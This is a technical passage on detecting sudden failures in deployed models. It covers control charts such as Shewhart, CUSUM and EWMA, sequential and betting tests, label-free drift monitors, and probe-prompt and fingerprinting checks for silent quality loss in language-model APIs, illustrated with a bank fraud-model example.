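3. The inputs have the same distribution as before, and the change affects neither the stored data nor the random draws. T therefore has the same distribution as before.
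4. The monitor raises an alarm when T passes a fixed threshold. Since the distribution of T hasn't changed, the probability of an alarm hasn't changed either. Before the change, it was the false-alarm rate, so it is the false-alarm rate now.

A daily check with a 5 percent false-alarm rate will still go off after 20 days on average, just as it would have without the failure. A more complicated formula for T doesn't help, because the proof holds for any function of the inputs. The proof assumes that the inputs are independent. If they aren't, it requires the distribution of the whole sequence of inputs to stay the same, including any patterns over time.

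*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives the same argument and reports a test in two domains, where changing only P(Y|X) had exactly zero effect on all of its label-free measures. An exact zero suggests that the test reused the same inputs with different outcomes, which would make it an illustration of the proof rather than separate evidence.

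The simulation by Lafrance and colleagues generated new people at each step, which is closer to real use. A test of reconstruction error never raised an alarm. The Jensen–Shannon divergence exceeded its threshold for at least one of the 22 inputs at 14 of the 21 measurements. But these alarms began before precision had fallen noticeably, and they did not follow the size of the change. They came from chance differences in small samples. A team might have credited the monitor with detecting the failure, although it would probably have raised just as many alarms if there had been no failure.

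Many real changes move the inputs, at least temporarily. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) points out that a team can miss a change if it compares only the start and end, yet detect it from the stages in between. For example, thieves might gradually move from electronics to groceries while honest customers move the other way at a different pace. The mix of payments would shift for a few weeks before returning to its old pattern. An abrupt change skips these stages, so it is harder to detect without outcomes.

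Label-free detection also requires a change in P(X), though such a change doesn't guarantee detection. *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that label-free methods can detect a change in P(X) alone or in both P(X) and P(Y|X). They can't reliably distinguish these cases, and either can reduce accuracy.

### What assumptions and fresh labels add

A team can learn more from unlabelled data if it assumes that part of the problem has stayed the same. Importance weighting assumes that P(Y|X) is constant. Black-box shift detection, one of the methods that Nguyen and colleagues compared with D3M, assumes instead that P(X|Y) is constant. For the bank, a constant P(X|Y) means that frauds and honest payments each look the way they did before, but the proportion of frauds can change.

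Suppose the model flags 70 percent of frauds and 4.5 percent of honest payments. If r is the share of payments that are fraudulent, it flags a share of

0.70r + 0.045(1 − r).

When 2 percent of payments are fraudulent, the model flags 5.8 percent of all payments. If the flagged share rises to 7.1 percent, the formula implies that fraud has doubled to about 4 percent of payments and that the model's error rate has risen from 5.0 to 5.5 percent. But the switch to cents could also make the model flag more payments, because it makes honest ones look large. The bank would then mistake a data fault for a rise in fraud. The bank can't use this calculation to test the assumption behind it, so it would have to inspect some of the flagged payments.

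Estimating accuracy from fresh labels requires fewer assumptions. Suppose the bank picks 200 payments at random each day and phones the cardholders. At the normal error rate of 5 percent, it expects 10 errors. If it raises an alarm at 16 or more, it gets a false alarm on about 4 percent of days. If the error rate doubles to 10 percent, it has about an 86 percent chance of detecting the change on the first day. The calls cover 2 percent of the day's payments and could save the bank from waiting a month for the true outcomes.

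The sample has to be random. Rabanser and colleagues' method of labelling the most unusual cases needs fewer labels when the inputs have shifted, but it cannot pick out useful cases if the inputs look normal. A random sample can miss a fault that affects one small server pool, so the bank might also sample a few payments from each pool. Some outcomes cannot be known early, such as whether a patient will be alive in two weeks. For other tasks, experts can supply labels early, and sequential tests of the error rate can use them as they arrive.

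### Failures that develop during a task

Robots are an easier case, because a failure can develop over several seconds and the outcome is known soon afterwards. Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues (2026), in *Streaming Failure Forecasting*, built a monitor for models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. A bumped camera can change the robot's view instantly and without warning, but each failing attempt at a task (an episode) may still show signs of trouble before it ends. Condition monitoring can then work within the episode.

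Each time the model outputs the robot's next movements, the monitor calculates a risk score from the model's internal features and the time elapsed. It raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold. After each episode, the monitor uses the outcome, success or failure, to adjust the last layer of its own small network. It changes the threshold only after a success, because an alarm can be false only if the robot succeeded. A false alarm raises the threshold by 0.045, and a success without an alarm lowers it by 0.005. These changes balance when one success in ten produces a false alarm.

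In the researchers' simulations, failed episodes always ran to the time limit, so they could have been identified by elapsed time alone. The researchers therefore counted an alarm as early only if it came sooner than the fastest success on the same task. On LIBERO-10, a set of ten long simulated tasks, the monitor gave an early alarm in 48 percent of failing episodes, compared with 39 percent for the same monitor without updates. It also had slightly fewer early false alarms, 7.3 percent against 9.0 percent. But when the lighting and the objects changed together, its overall false-alarm rate on the simulated tests rose to between 19 and 37 percent.

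The monitor itself can stop working after a sudden change. Jadhav and colleagues replayed 434 recorded runs of real robot arms and switched the task or the model version without telling the monitor. They measured how often the monitor gave a failing run a higher peak score than a successful run of the same task, which would happen 50 percent of the time by chance. A monitor without updates did this 62 percent of the time before the switch and about 54 percent afterwards. A monitor that kept updating averaged about 66 percent after the switch, although both were at 53 percent in the first ten runs. By runs 21 to 30, the updating monitor had reached 71 percent and the other was at 51 percent.

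For those first ten runs, neither version was much better than guessing. These were also replays, so no alarm stopped a robot. An alarm that counts as early may still come too late to help, because the robot may already have dropped the object.

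## Setting alarms: how fast a sudden change can be caught

All the monitors so far raise an alarm when a number passes a threshold. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms but longer delays in detecting failures. The average run length (ARL), the expected number of observations before an alarm, measures both effects. If nothing has changed, any alarm is false, so the ARL should be long. After a failure begins, the ARL is the average detection delay, so it should be short.

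The bank's phone survey raises an alarm when it finds 16 or more errors in 200 payments. With no change in the error rate, it gives a false alarm on about 4 percent of days, so the ARL is 1/0.04 = 25 days. If the error rate doubles, the daily chance of an alarm rises to 86 percent and the ARL falls to about 1.2 days.

### Judging each observation separately

The survey's rule is a simple form of the Shewhart chart, which the engineer Walter Shewhart devised for factories in the 1920s. The usual version raises an alarm when an observation is more than three standard deviations from the normal mean. For normally distributed data, each observation has a 0.0027 probability of causing a false alarm, so false alarms are about 370 observations apart on average (the ARL). If the mean jumps by one standard deviation, the probability of an alarm rises to 0.0228 and the average delay is 44 observations.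 After a jump of three standard deviations, half of all observations raise an alarm, so the average delay is two observations.

These figures are numbers of observations, so the time they represent depends on how often the team measures. An ARL of 370 means about one false alarm a year for a daily error count, but about four a day for a latency reading taken every minute. Widening the latency limits to 4.8σ would reduce false alarms to one a year and barely delay the detection of severe faults. The earlier jump in latency from 100 to 150 milliseconds, which is 10σ, would still almost certainly raise an alarm at the first reading.

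The ARL is also sensitive to errors in the reference data. If the team underestimates σ by 10 percent, its 3σ limits are really at 2.7σ, and false alarms come every 144 observations on average instead of every 370.

### Adding up small deviations

A CUSUM (cumulative sum) chart detects smaller jumps by adding up evidence from successive observations. The program first converts each observation x into y = (x − μ)/σ, its distance from the normal mean in standard deviations. It then updates a running sum that starts at zero:

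Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − k).

The chart raises an alarm when C exceeds a limit h. A second sum, with −y in place of y, detects falls. The allowance k pulls the sum back towards zero while the process is normal. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, recommends setting k to half the jump that the team wants to detect, because the chart then detects that jump at least as fast, on average, as any other chart with the same ARL between false alarms. Common settings are k = 0.5 and h = 5.

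Suppose latency rises from 100 to 107.5 milliseconds, a jump of 1.5σ. Each reading now adds 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 to the sum on average, so C passes 5 after about six minutes. A Shewhart chart would take about 15 minutes. The sum keeps rising, so the CUSUM alarm lasts until someone repairs the fault, unlike the alarm that compared each reading with the previous hour.

An EWMA (exponentially weighted moving average) chart instead tracks an average that gives the most weight to recent observations:

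zᵢ = λxᵢ + (1 − λ)zᵢ₋₁.

An exponentially weighted moving average (EWMA) chart tracks a running average z, which gives weight λ to the newest observation and 1 − λ to the previous value of z. Theainitial value of z is the normal mean, and the chart raises an alarm when z is too far from that mean. After many observations, the standard deviation of z settles at σ√(λ/(2 − λ)), where σ is the standard deviation of a single observation. With λ = 0.2, this is σ/3, so a limit of 2.938 standard deviations of z lies about 0.98σ from the mean. A jump of 3σ moves z by an average of 0.6σ after one observation and 1.08σ after two, so an alarm usually comes after two or three.

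*Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, a chapter of an online textbook, compares the three charts on one short series. The series has seven random readings with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 5, followed by eight with a mean of 56.6. The Shewhart chart raises no alarm. EWMA raises one at the third reading after the jump, and CUSUM at the fifth. Results from a single series depend heavily on luck, so the average delays in the next table are a better guide.

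| Jump in the mean | Shewhart, 3σ limits | CUSUM, k = 0.5, h = 5 | EWMA, λ = 0.2 | EWMA, λ = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (gap between false alarms) | 370 | 465 | 465 | 370 |
| 0.5σ | 155 | 38 | 40 | 58 |
| 1σ | 44 | 10.4 | 10.4 | 12.7 |
| 2σ | 6.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 | 3.4 |
| 3σ | 2.0 | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.0 |

CUSUM is four times as fast as the Shewhart chart for a jump of 1σ but slightly slower for one of 3σ. In a longer table from JMP, a maker of statistics software, the Shewhart chart becomes faster somewhere between 2.5σ and 3σ. The comparison slightly favors the Shewhart chart, which gives more false alarms here. With limits wide enough for an ARL of 465 between false alarms, it would need about 52 observations to catch the 1σ jump. EWMA with λ = 0.4 has the same ARL between false alarms as the Shewhart chart and is at least as fast for every jump in the table, so it is a good default for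 a team that wants only one chart. According to the textbook, many users run a CUSUM and a Shewhart chart together, though two charts produce more false alarms than one.

The server fault described earlier added 30 errors a day to a normal count of 500 with a standard deviation of 22, a jump of about 1.4σ. If outcomes arrived promptly, a Shewhart chart would take about 19 days on average to detect the jump, and CUSUM would take about six.

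Batching also affects the delay. In the textbook's example, a Shewhart chart that plots averages of five measurements detects a 1σ jump after about 22 measurements, instead of 44 for a chart of single measurements, because averaging reduces the noise. But it needs at least five measurements to detect a 3σ jump, while the chart of single measurements needs two on average. Frequent checks on small batches therefore suit a team that mainly fears large failures.

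Two refinements of CUSUM are useful around a release or a repair. The first is a head start, which starts the sum at h/2 instead of zero. If a 1σ jump is already present at the start, this reduces the detection delay from 10.4 observations to about 6.4, while the ARL between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430. The trade is worthwhile because an engineer who has just changed something has good reason to suspect a fault.

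The second uses the sum to estimate the new mean, as

μ + kσ + σC/N,

where N is the number of observations since C was last zero. That last zero is also a rough guide to when the fault began, which can help engineers match it to a release. The guide can be wrong, though. In the textbook's series, C had been above zero since the second reading, so N includes six readings from before the jump. The estimated mean is 55.2 instead of 56.6, and the apparent start is six readings too early.

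### A window that adjusts its own length

CUSUM and EWMA need a known normal mean. ADWIN (adaptive windowing), which Albert Bifet and Ricard Gavaldà introduced in 2007, learns the mean from recent data instead. It keeps a window of past values, such as 0 for each correct prediction and 1 for each error. The window grows while the data look stable. After each new value, ADWIN tries many ways of splitting the window into an older and a newer part. If the averages of the two parts differ by more than a limit, it raises an alarm and drops the older part.

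For parts of size n₀ and n₁ in a window of n values, the original limit is

√((1/2m) ln(4n/δ)), where 1/m = 1/n₀ + 1/n₁

and δ sets how readily the program raises false alarms.

Suppose the window holds 100,000 labelled predictions with a 5 percent error rate, and δ is 0.002. If the error rate jumps to 50 percent, the newer part of the window needs about 47 predictions before the difference in error rates exceeds the limit. If it jumps to 8 percent, the newer part needs about 12,000. A later formula accounts for the low variance of rare errors and reduces the 12,000 to about 2,800.

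ADWIN suits a team that retrains its model whenever customers change. It suits a broken data feed less well, because after detecting a change it drops the older part of its data window, which clears the alarm while the fault continues.

### The best possible delay

In 1971 the statistician Gary Lorden worked out how fast any alarm rule can be. He considered the worst-case delay, which assumes that the change comes at the least convenient moment for the rule. For a very long ARL between false alarms, the smallest possible worst-case delay is about

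ln(ARL) / D,

and CUSUM achieves it if the team knows both the normal distribution and the changed one. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the changed distribution from the normal one, which measures how much evidence of the change an average observation carries. For an error rate that jumps from p to q,

D = q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This formula follows from a CUSUM of labelled predictions. Each error adds ln(q/p) to the sum, and each correct prediction adds ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)), which is negative when q is larger than p. If the bank wants to detect a jump from p = 5 percent to q = 50 percent, an error adds 2.30 and a correct prediction subtracts 0.64. After the jump, half the predictions are wrong, so the sum rises by an average of D = 0.83 per prediction. For one false alarm per 100,000 labelled predictions, the alarm threshold is ln(100,000) = 11.5, which the sum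 reaches after about 11.5/0.83 = 14 predictions.

For a jump from 5 to 8 percent, D is only 0.0081, and the formula gives about 1,400 predictions. This is too pessimistic. A threshold of ln(ARL) guarantees at least the intended ARL, but when each prediction carries little evidence, the actual ARL is far longer. Here it would be more than 10 million predictions instead of 100,000, so the bank could lower the threshold and get its alarm sooner. A standard approximation for CUSUM with threshold b is

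ARL with no change ≈ (eᵇ − b − 1)/D₀,
delay after the change ≈ (b − 1 + e⁻ᵇ)/D,

where D₀ is the same divergence with p and q swapped. The next table uses it to choose b for one false alarm per 100,000 predictions.

| Jump in the error rate | Labels needed, Lorden's formula | Labels needed, CUSUM approximation |
|---|---|---|
| 5% to 50% | 14 | 12 |
| 5% to 10% | 560 | 310 |
| 5% to 8% | 1,400 | 690 |
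| 5% to 5.36% | 86,000 | 14,000 |

The simple formula works well for large jumps but is six times too high in the last row. In both columns, the number of labels needed rises quickly as the jump shrinks. These counts include only labels that have arrived, so any label delay adds to the detection time.

When the jump is large, reducing false alarms adds relatively little delay, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the ARL. Going from one false alarm per 100,000 labels to one per million multiplies the ARL by ten but adds only about three labels to the 14-label delay.

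### When a failure affects a small share of the traffic

The last row of the table describes a severe failure hidden in a large total. Suppose 0.8 percent of requests go to the wrong servers, roughly as happened in a routing fault at Anthropic that the next section describes. If the error rate for those requests jumps from 5 to 50 percent, the overall rate becomes

0.992 × 5% + 0.008 × 50% = 5.36%.

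CUSUM needs about 14,000 labelled predictions to detect this change. The bank would collect that many in a day and a half if it learned the outcome of every payment immediately, but it would need 70 days if it relied on 200 phone calls a day.

If all the affected payments pass through one server pool, the bank can monitor that pool as a separate slice. Only one label in 125 comes from the pool, so one false alarm per 100,000 labels overall means one per 800 pool labels. Lorden's formula then gives a delay of ln(800)/0.83, or about eight pool labels, which the bank collects in about 1,000 labels overall.

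In practice, the bank doesn't know which pool will fail. If it monitors 100 pools and wants the same total number of false alarms, each pool can cause only a hundredth of them. The ARL for the affected pool must then be 80,000 of its own labels. The delay rises to about 14 labels from the pool, or 1,700 overall, which is still about eight times faster than monitoring the total. Even if the bank allowed only one false alarm per 12.5 million labels overall, it would detect the failure after 2,400 labels.

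Collecting 1,700 labels takes eight or nine days at 200 random phone calls a day. So many labels are needed because fewer than two of each day's calls go to the affected pool.

### Many tests on many days

Most monitoring systems don't follow one carefully designed chart. They run dozens of separate tests every day, often at the 5 percent level. With 50 independent tests and no change in the data, the chance of at least one false alarm on a given day is

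1 − 0.95⁵⁰ = 92%.

On average, 2.5 of the 50 tests raise a false alarm each day. To reduce this to one false alarm a year across all the tests, the team would have to widen the limits from about 2σ to about 4σ. The average delay in catching a 3σ jump in one measurement would then rise from 1.2 days to 6.6, but a 10σ jump would still raise an alarm on the first day.

*When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (July 2026) tested five detectors in simulated 30-day cycles with census data on about 30,000 people. Each day, a program drew a random batch from the same data as the reference, so any alarm was false. The population stability index (PSI), with the usual threshold of 0.2, raised far too many false alarms on small batches.

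| Records per day | Days with a PSI alarm, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| 50 | 30.0 |
| 100 | 29.0 |
| 150 | 12.2 |
| 200 | 1.6 |
| 250 | 0.4 |

The result for 100 records is worse than expected from sampling noise alone. By the chi-square approximation, each of the 14 features should pass 0.2 on about 2 percent of days, so about seven days should have an alarm. Rare categories that leave a bin empty probably explain the additional alarms.

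The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test raised an alarm on fewer than one day in 30, whatever the batch size. That is surprisingly few, because 14 independent tests at the 5 percent level should raise an alarm on about 15 days in 30, and a single test on 1.5. The software may already have corrected for the number of features. The study concludes that a Bonferroni correction greatly reduced false alarms, but its detailed results don't support this, because they are identical with and without the correction. It also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05 divided by 14 is 0.0036.

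A second experiment raised everyone's age by a total of 5 to 20 years, spread over ten days. Because this change was gradual, the detection delays partly reflect how slowly the ages rose.

| Final rise in age | First KS alarm | Rise in age by then, if even |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | Day 7.4 | 3.7 years |
| 10 years | Day 4.2 | 4.2 years |
| 15 years | Day 2.2 | 3.3 years |
| 20 years | Day 2.0 | 4.0 years |

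The last column suggests that the KS test usually detected the change once ages had risen by about four years, however fast they were rising. So a sudden rise of ten years would probably raise an alarm on the first day. Maximum mean discrepancy, which did best in the comparison at Trendyol, never detected the change here with its default settings.

### Tests that remain valid under constant checking

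A related problem arises when a team keeps adding labels to one data set and repeats the same test. An ordinary 95 percent confidence bound is valid for a single test. If the bank recalculates the bound after every new label and raises an alarm the first time it passes the limit, random fluctuations will eventually cause a false alarm even if the error rate is exactly at the limit.

In *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2022) tested a bound designed to be wrong 10 percent of the time on random series of 1,000 values. When they checked it repeatedly, the share of series with at least one false alarm soon passed 10 percent.

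A Bonferroni correction can divide the permitted error among the checks, but it wastes much of the information in the data because successive checks use mostly the same labels. If the checks continue indefinitely, their shares also have to keep shrinking. For example, if the total permitted error is 5 percent and the first check gets half of it, the second a quarter and so on, the thirtieth gets about 1 in 20 billion.

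Podkopaev and Ramdas instead base their test on a confidence sequence, a series of bounds that all hold at the same time with a stated probability.

1. Calculate an upper bound on the model's past error rate from labelled reference data.
2. After each new label or small batch of labels, update a lower bound on the average error rate since deployment.
3. Raise an alarm when the lower bound exceeds the upper bound plus a chosen tolerance.

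The probability that the test raises a false alarm is at most δ, however long it runs, whereas a Shewhart control chart is certain to raise one eventually. The test needs true outcomes for at least some predictions, though they can arrive late. It assumes that observations are independent and that each prediction's loss lies within fixed limits, such as 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, but it assumes nothing about the kind of shift.

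Uncertainty about past errors makes the test less sensitive. In one of the researchers' simulations, 1,000 reference records left a margin of about 2.5 percentage points. With that margin, a past error rate of 5 percent and a tolerance of 2 points, the bank would get an alarm only after the test showed an error rate above 9.5 percent. The researchers point out that a team can use a fixed limit instead. The bank already has a limit of 7 percent, so it could skip the first step.

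The test distinguishes harmful shifts from harmless ones. The researchers trained a model on ordinary images of handwritten digits, then gave it images in which the digits were blurred, moved or scribbled on. Only the moved digits consistently raised the error rate enough to trigger an alarm, although people might consider moving them the mildest change. A test for changes in the pixels would probably have flagged all three.

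The main weakness for sudden failures is that the second step averages errors over every label since deployment. Suppose the bank has 100,000 labels with a 5 percent error rate when the rate jumps to 50 percent. The average won't reach 7 percent until about 4,650 more labels have arrived, whereas CUSUM would need about a dozen to detect the change. As a remedy, Podkopaev and Ramdas describe starting a new test at every observation and raising an alarm when any of them does. Lorden showed that the ARL between false alarms is then at least 1/δ. This method responds faster, but it no longer limits the probability of ever raising a false alarm.

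### Betting against the model

Timans, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift*, test the current error rate instead of the average since deployment. Their method treats monitoring as a series of bets that the error rate is above a limit ε. The program starts with a wealth of 1 and updates it after each outcome:

Mₜ = Mₜ₋₁ × (1 + λₜ(zₜ − ε)),

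where z is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct prediction, and λ is the size of the bet. The program has to choose λ before it sees the outcome. If the error rate never exceeds ε, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance that the wealth ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching 1/δ therefore triggers the alarm.

Suppose the bank uses its limit of 7 percent, sets δ to 0.1 and always bets with λ = 2. Each error multiplies the wealth by 2.86, and each correct prediction multiplies it by 0.86. If half the predictions are wrong from the start, the wealth reaches 10 after about five predictions. But if the model first runs normally for 1,000 predictions, the wealth shrinks almost to nothing and takes about 200 predictions after the jump to recover. Timans and colleagues prove a worst-case bound on the delay that grows in the same way with the length of the normal period.

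To limit this problem, they adjust the size of the bet. The program bets nothing while its estimate of the error rate is below ε, so its wealth stays the same. It can base that estimate on a sliding window of recent outcomes, which helps it detect a new failure sooner. The guarantee still holds because each bet depends only on past outcomes.

They tested the method on a detector meant to distinguish photographs of house numbers from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. The error limit was 10 percent, and δ was 0.1. In one experiment, the input switched abruptly to only house numbers early in the run. The table gives the average delay over a range of detector settings, without a sliding window.

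| Labels per step | Delay in steps | Labels used |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 91 | 91 |
| 10 | 28 | 280 |
| 50 | 23 | 1,150 |

The first row probably overstates the delay, because the program ran no tests during the first 100 steps. Larger batches shorten the delay in steps but use more labels, so they help only if labels are plentiful. Using a window of the last ten steps cut the delay for batches of 50 from 23 steps to 11.

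In another experiment, the share of house numbers rose by 5 percentage points every 200 steps. With one label per step, the betting method's average delay was 563 steps without a window and 349 with a window of 50. A simpler rule, which raised an alarm when the average error in the same window passed 10 percent, took 77 steps. But it exceeded the false-alarm limit for 71 percent of the detector settings, while the betting method had no false alarms.

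The researchers also tested the method on a model that predicts the wear of a ship's gas turbine from its sensor readings. The model became less accurate as the turbine decayed beyond the range in the training data. A window of 200 readings reduced the average delay from 1,416 readings to 419. The method does not require independent observations, which is an advantage with machine data. However, in all these tests it received the true outcome straight after each prediction.

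### Sequential tests without new labels

Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024) adapt the test by Podkopaev and Ramdas for cases where outcomes arrive too late to be useful, in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*. A second model learns to predict the first model's errors from the inputs. They use labelled reference data to choose a cut-off for the predicted error, so that at most 20 percent of the cases above it are false flags, meaning cases whose true error is low. In deployment, the program tracks the share of inputs above the cut-off and subtracts the rate of false flags in the reference data. It raises an alarm when a confidence sequence shows that high errors have become more common.

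The second model can be quite inaccurate, because it only has to rank most high-error cases above most low-error ones. In experiments on thousands of artificial shifts in four data sets, it explained only 10 to 26 percent of the variation in errors. The method still detected 83 percent of the shifts that the same test flagged as harmful when run on the true errors, and 11 percent of its alarms were false. Averaging the predicted errors instead detected 67 percent, with 41 percent of alarms false.

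A more realistic experiment used US census data. The researchers trained a model for each state to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, then switched it to data from another state or a later year after 3,300 records. The method detected 48 percent of the harmful shifts, while averaging the predicted errors detected only 1 percent. Only 1.9 percent of the method's alarms were false. Its average alarm came at record 3,727, about 430 records after the switch, but that average excludes the 52 percent of harmful shifts that the method missed.

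The false-alarm guarantee assumes that false flags do not become more common after deployment, which the team cannot check without labels. Suppose the fraud model used to make many errors on late-night phone payments, so the second model flags them. If many honest customers start to pay this way and the fraud model classifies their payments correctly, false flags increase and can cause a false alarm. The researchers found only small violations of this assumption in their own experiments.

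The second model also sees only the inputs, so this method, like other label-free monitors, cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone.

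## Detecting sudden loss of quality in language-model services

A label-free monitor cannot detect a failure in which both the inputs and the model stay the same. But language-model services often fail because the model or the software that runs it has changed, while users keep asking the same kinds of question. The provider or a customer can look for such a change by sending the service a fixed set of questions and comparing the new answers with earlier ones.

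### Why a worse answer raises no error

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called the temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero, the software should always pick the most probable token.

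A language model keeps generating text when a fault distorts its token probabilities. The software still picks a token at every step and finishes the answer, and the server still reports success. The output is valid text, but it may be a program that doesn't run or wrong advice.

The checks on the fraud model depend on scores in a known range and on the bank eventually learning which payments were fraudulent. They are little use for a language model that gives advice, because text has no such range and the provider may never learn whether the advice was good. A changed answer isn't a reliable warning either, because a model that is working properly can answer the same question differently each time.

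Many customers use a model through an API, an interface that lets their own programs send requests to the provider. They see the returned text and the name of the model they requested, but have no direct way to check which model wrote the text.

### Questions with known answers

Probe prompts are a fixed set of questions that a team sends regularly to a live model to see whether its answers have changed. If the team already knows the right answers, it can measure accuracy without waiting for labels. Choosing how many questions to send is difficult.

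Suppose a model answers 80 percent of questions correctly and a fault reduces this to 77 percent. If the team asks each version a separate random set of questions, it needs

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

questions per version, where p₁ and p₂ are the two accuracies. The 1.96 sets the false-alarm rate at 5 percent, and the 0.84 gives an 80 percent chance of detecting the drop. The result is about 2,900. With only 100 questions, the standard error of each accuracy would be 4 percentage points, which is more than the drop itself. Severe failures are far easier to detect. For a fall from 80 to 40 percent, the formula gives about 20 questions.

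A team needs fewer questions if it gives both versions the same ones. Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs get significantly worse*, adapt a 1947 test that ignores questions that both versions get right or both get wrong. Suppose b questions change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right. If the model is no worse, each change is equally likely to go either way, so the test calculates the probability of at least b heads in b + c tosses of a fair coin.

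At the same error levels as before, their formula implies a need for roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × f / δ²

questions, where f is the share of questions whose score changes and δ is the drop in accuracy. If the score changes on 10 percent of questions, a drop of 3 points takes about 870 questions instead of 2,900. In a typical result, about 57 questions would change from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right.

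Randomness in a model's answers reduces this advantage. When the researchers ran a small model repeatedly at a temperature of 0.3, about 20 percent of scores changed each time, and at that rate the team would need about 1,700 questions. But in ten runs of a 12,032-question test, the scores on nearly half of the questions never changed. The other questions still captured 86 to 89 percent of the changes in two compressed versions of the model, so a team could almost halve the number of questions in each check.

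The number of changed answers is a poor guide to harm, because even harmless changes alter some answers. Kübler and colleagues reran one model with the same settings, then with different software, fewer chips and another type of chip. Between 1.3 and 2.8 percent of scores changed, with no significant loss of accuracy. One compressed version changed 8.7 percent of scores and was just as accurate as the original, while another changed 9.0 percent and lost 0.79 points of accuracy.

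The smallest drop the paper reports as significant was 0.29 points, on about 20,000 questions. The evidence is modest, since the main p-value was 0.025 and the paper reports tests of 13 altered versions. The paper's formula gives only about a 65 percent chance of detecting a true drop of that size. By contrast, one compressed model fell from 57 to 18 percent, apparently because of a bug in the program that ran it. About 20 questions would have been enough to detect that drop.

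### Probes that never reach the fault

These calculations assume that the fault affects every request. If it affects a share s, and each probe reaches the faulty servers independently, the chance that n probes all miss them is (1 − s)ⁿ. With 0.8 percent of requests misrouted, 100 probes all miss the fault 45 percent of the time (0.992¹⁰⁰ = 0.45). A 95 percent chance of at least one hit takes

ln(0.05) / ln(0.992),

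or about 375 probes. If the share rises to 16 percent, 18 probes are enough.

The probes may not be independent, though. Some services use "sticky" routing, which tends to send a user's follow-up requests to the same server. If a team sent all 100 probes in one conversation and they all went to one server, the chance of missing the fault would be 99.2 percent, the same as for a single probe. Starting a new conversation for each probe would help if the service chooses a server separately for each conversation.

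Even if a test question reaches the wrong server, it may not reveal the problem. A model that is right 80 percent of the time gets about 75 of 375 questions wrong anyway, so one more wrong answer wouldn't stand out. If 0.8 percent of requests were misrouted and accuracy on them fell from 80 to 40 percent, overall accuracy would fall by only 0.32 points, and an unpaired comparison would need about 245,000 questions per version to detect the drop. The provider can instead test each server pool separately, where about 20 questions would be enough. Customers usually can't do this because they can't choose which server handles their requests.

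### Changed behaviour and lost ability

In 2023, users and researchers argued over whether OpenAI's GPT-4 had become worse. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* compared GPT-4's March and June versions on tasks such as deciding whether a number is prime. The study's researchers also read eight of the March version's step-by-step answers, seven of which reached the right conclusion. The reasoning was mostly sound, with occasional arithmetic errors.

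A lower score in such a comparison can come from changed behaviour instead of lost ability. Suppose a model can't test for primes and always guesses "prime". On a set that contains only primes, it scores 100 percent. If an update makes it always guess "not prime", its score falls to zero, although it is no worse at arithmetic. On a set with equal numbers of primes and non-primes, it would score 50 percent before and after the update. A model might also start to put formatting marks around the programs it writes. An automatic test that runs the whole answer as code would then fail every program, even correct ones.

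If a customer's software can't handle the formatting marks, the service fails for that customer just as it would if the model had lost an ability. But the customer can remove the marks with a line of code, whereas only the provider can restore a lost ability.

The comparison also involved openly different versions, not a silent change, as Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They add that this kind of testing takes thousands of requests. They describe a later attempt to run standard tests on five models four times a day, which cost $5 a day and ended after 40 days.

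### Comparing samples of answers

A team can check whether a model has changed by collecting its answers to the same prompts in two periods and running a two-sample test on them. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers. Model equality testing uses a version of maximum mean discrepancy that measures how similar two answers are by counting the positions where their tokens match. *You've Changed* (2025) uses simpler features, such as the number of words and the share of words with more than six letters, and compares their distributions with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. It reports that this method can distinguish between models and detect subtle instructions secretly added to the prompt.

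Small changes to a model are harder to detect. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) applied model equality testing to compressed versions of small models. The test detected them less than 20 percent of the time, and usually only about 5 percent. It worked better with larger models, but did no better than chance when a substitute supplied only 20 percent of the answers. A change in the software that runs the model could also cause a false alarm.

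Very short answers can carry a lot of information about a model. In *One Token Is Enough*, Bruckner (2026) asked 165 models for things like a random number, a colour or an animal, in four languages. Models are bad at choosing randomly, and each has its own biases. When asked for a number between 1 and 100, one model returned 42 every time, while another mostly returned 47. Bruckner used 40 combinations of task and language, usually with 30 repetitions, and measured how much the distributions of answers differed. The survey took about 326,000 requests and cost $34.44, or $0.21 per model.

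To check a model's identity, a team compares its answers with a stored set and accepts the model if the difference is below a threshold. The equal error rate is the error rate at the threshold where the method rejects genuine models as often as it accepts impostors.

| Combinations used | Requests at 15 repetitions | Equal error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 23.3% |
| 8 | 120 | 10.6% |
| 16 | 240 | 9.5% |
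| 40 | 600 | 7.3% |

Even the last figure is too high for frequent checks, because an hourly check at that threshold would give almost two false alarms a day. The method is better suited to occasional checks, for instance after customers complain. The impostors were also other models, most of which differ more from the genuine one than a slightly damaged copy would. Bruckner did not measure how much the answers drift over several months.

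The survey suggests that services offering the same model can differ more than customers might expect. In 10 of 34 pairs of providers offering the same model, the two services differed more than different models did in the most similar 5 percent of comparisons. These differences can have innocent causes, such as the use of an approved compressed version.

### Tracking token probabilities

Some APIs return the probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the answer. These probabilities can change before the chosen token does. If a fault lowers the probability of "yes" from 90 to 85 percent, most answers are still "yes", but the returned probability changes in every answer.

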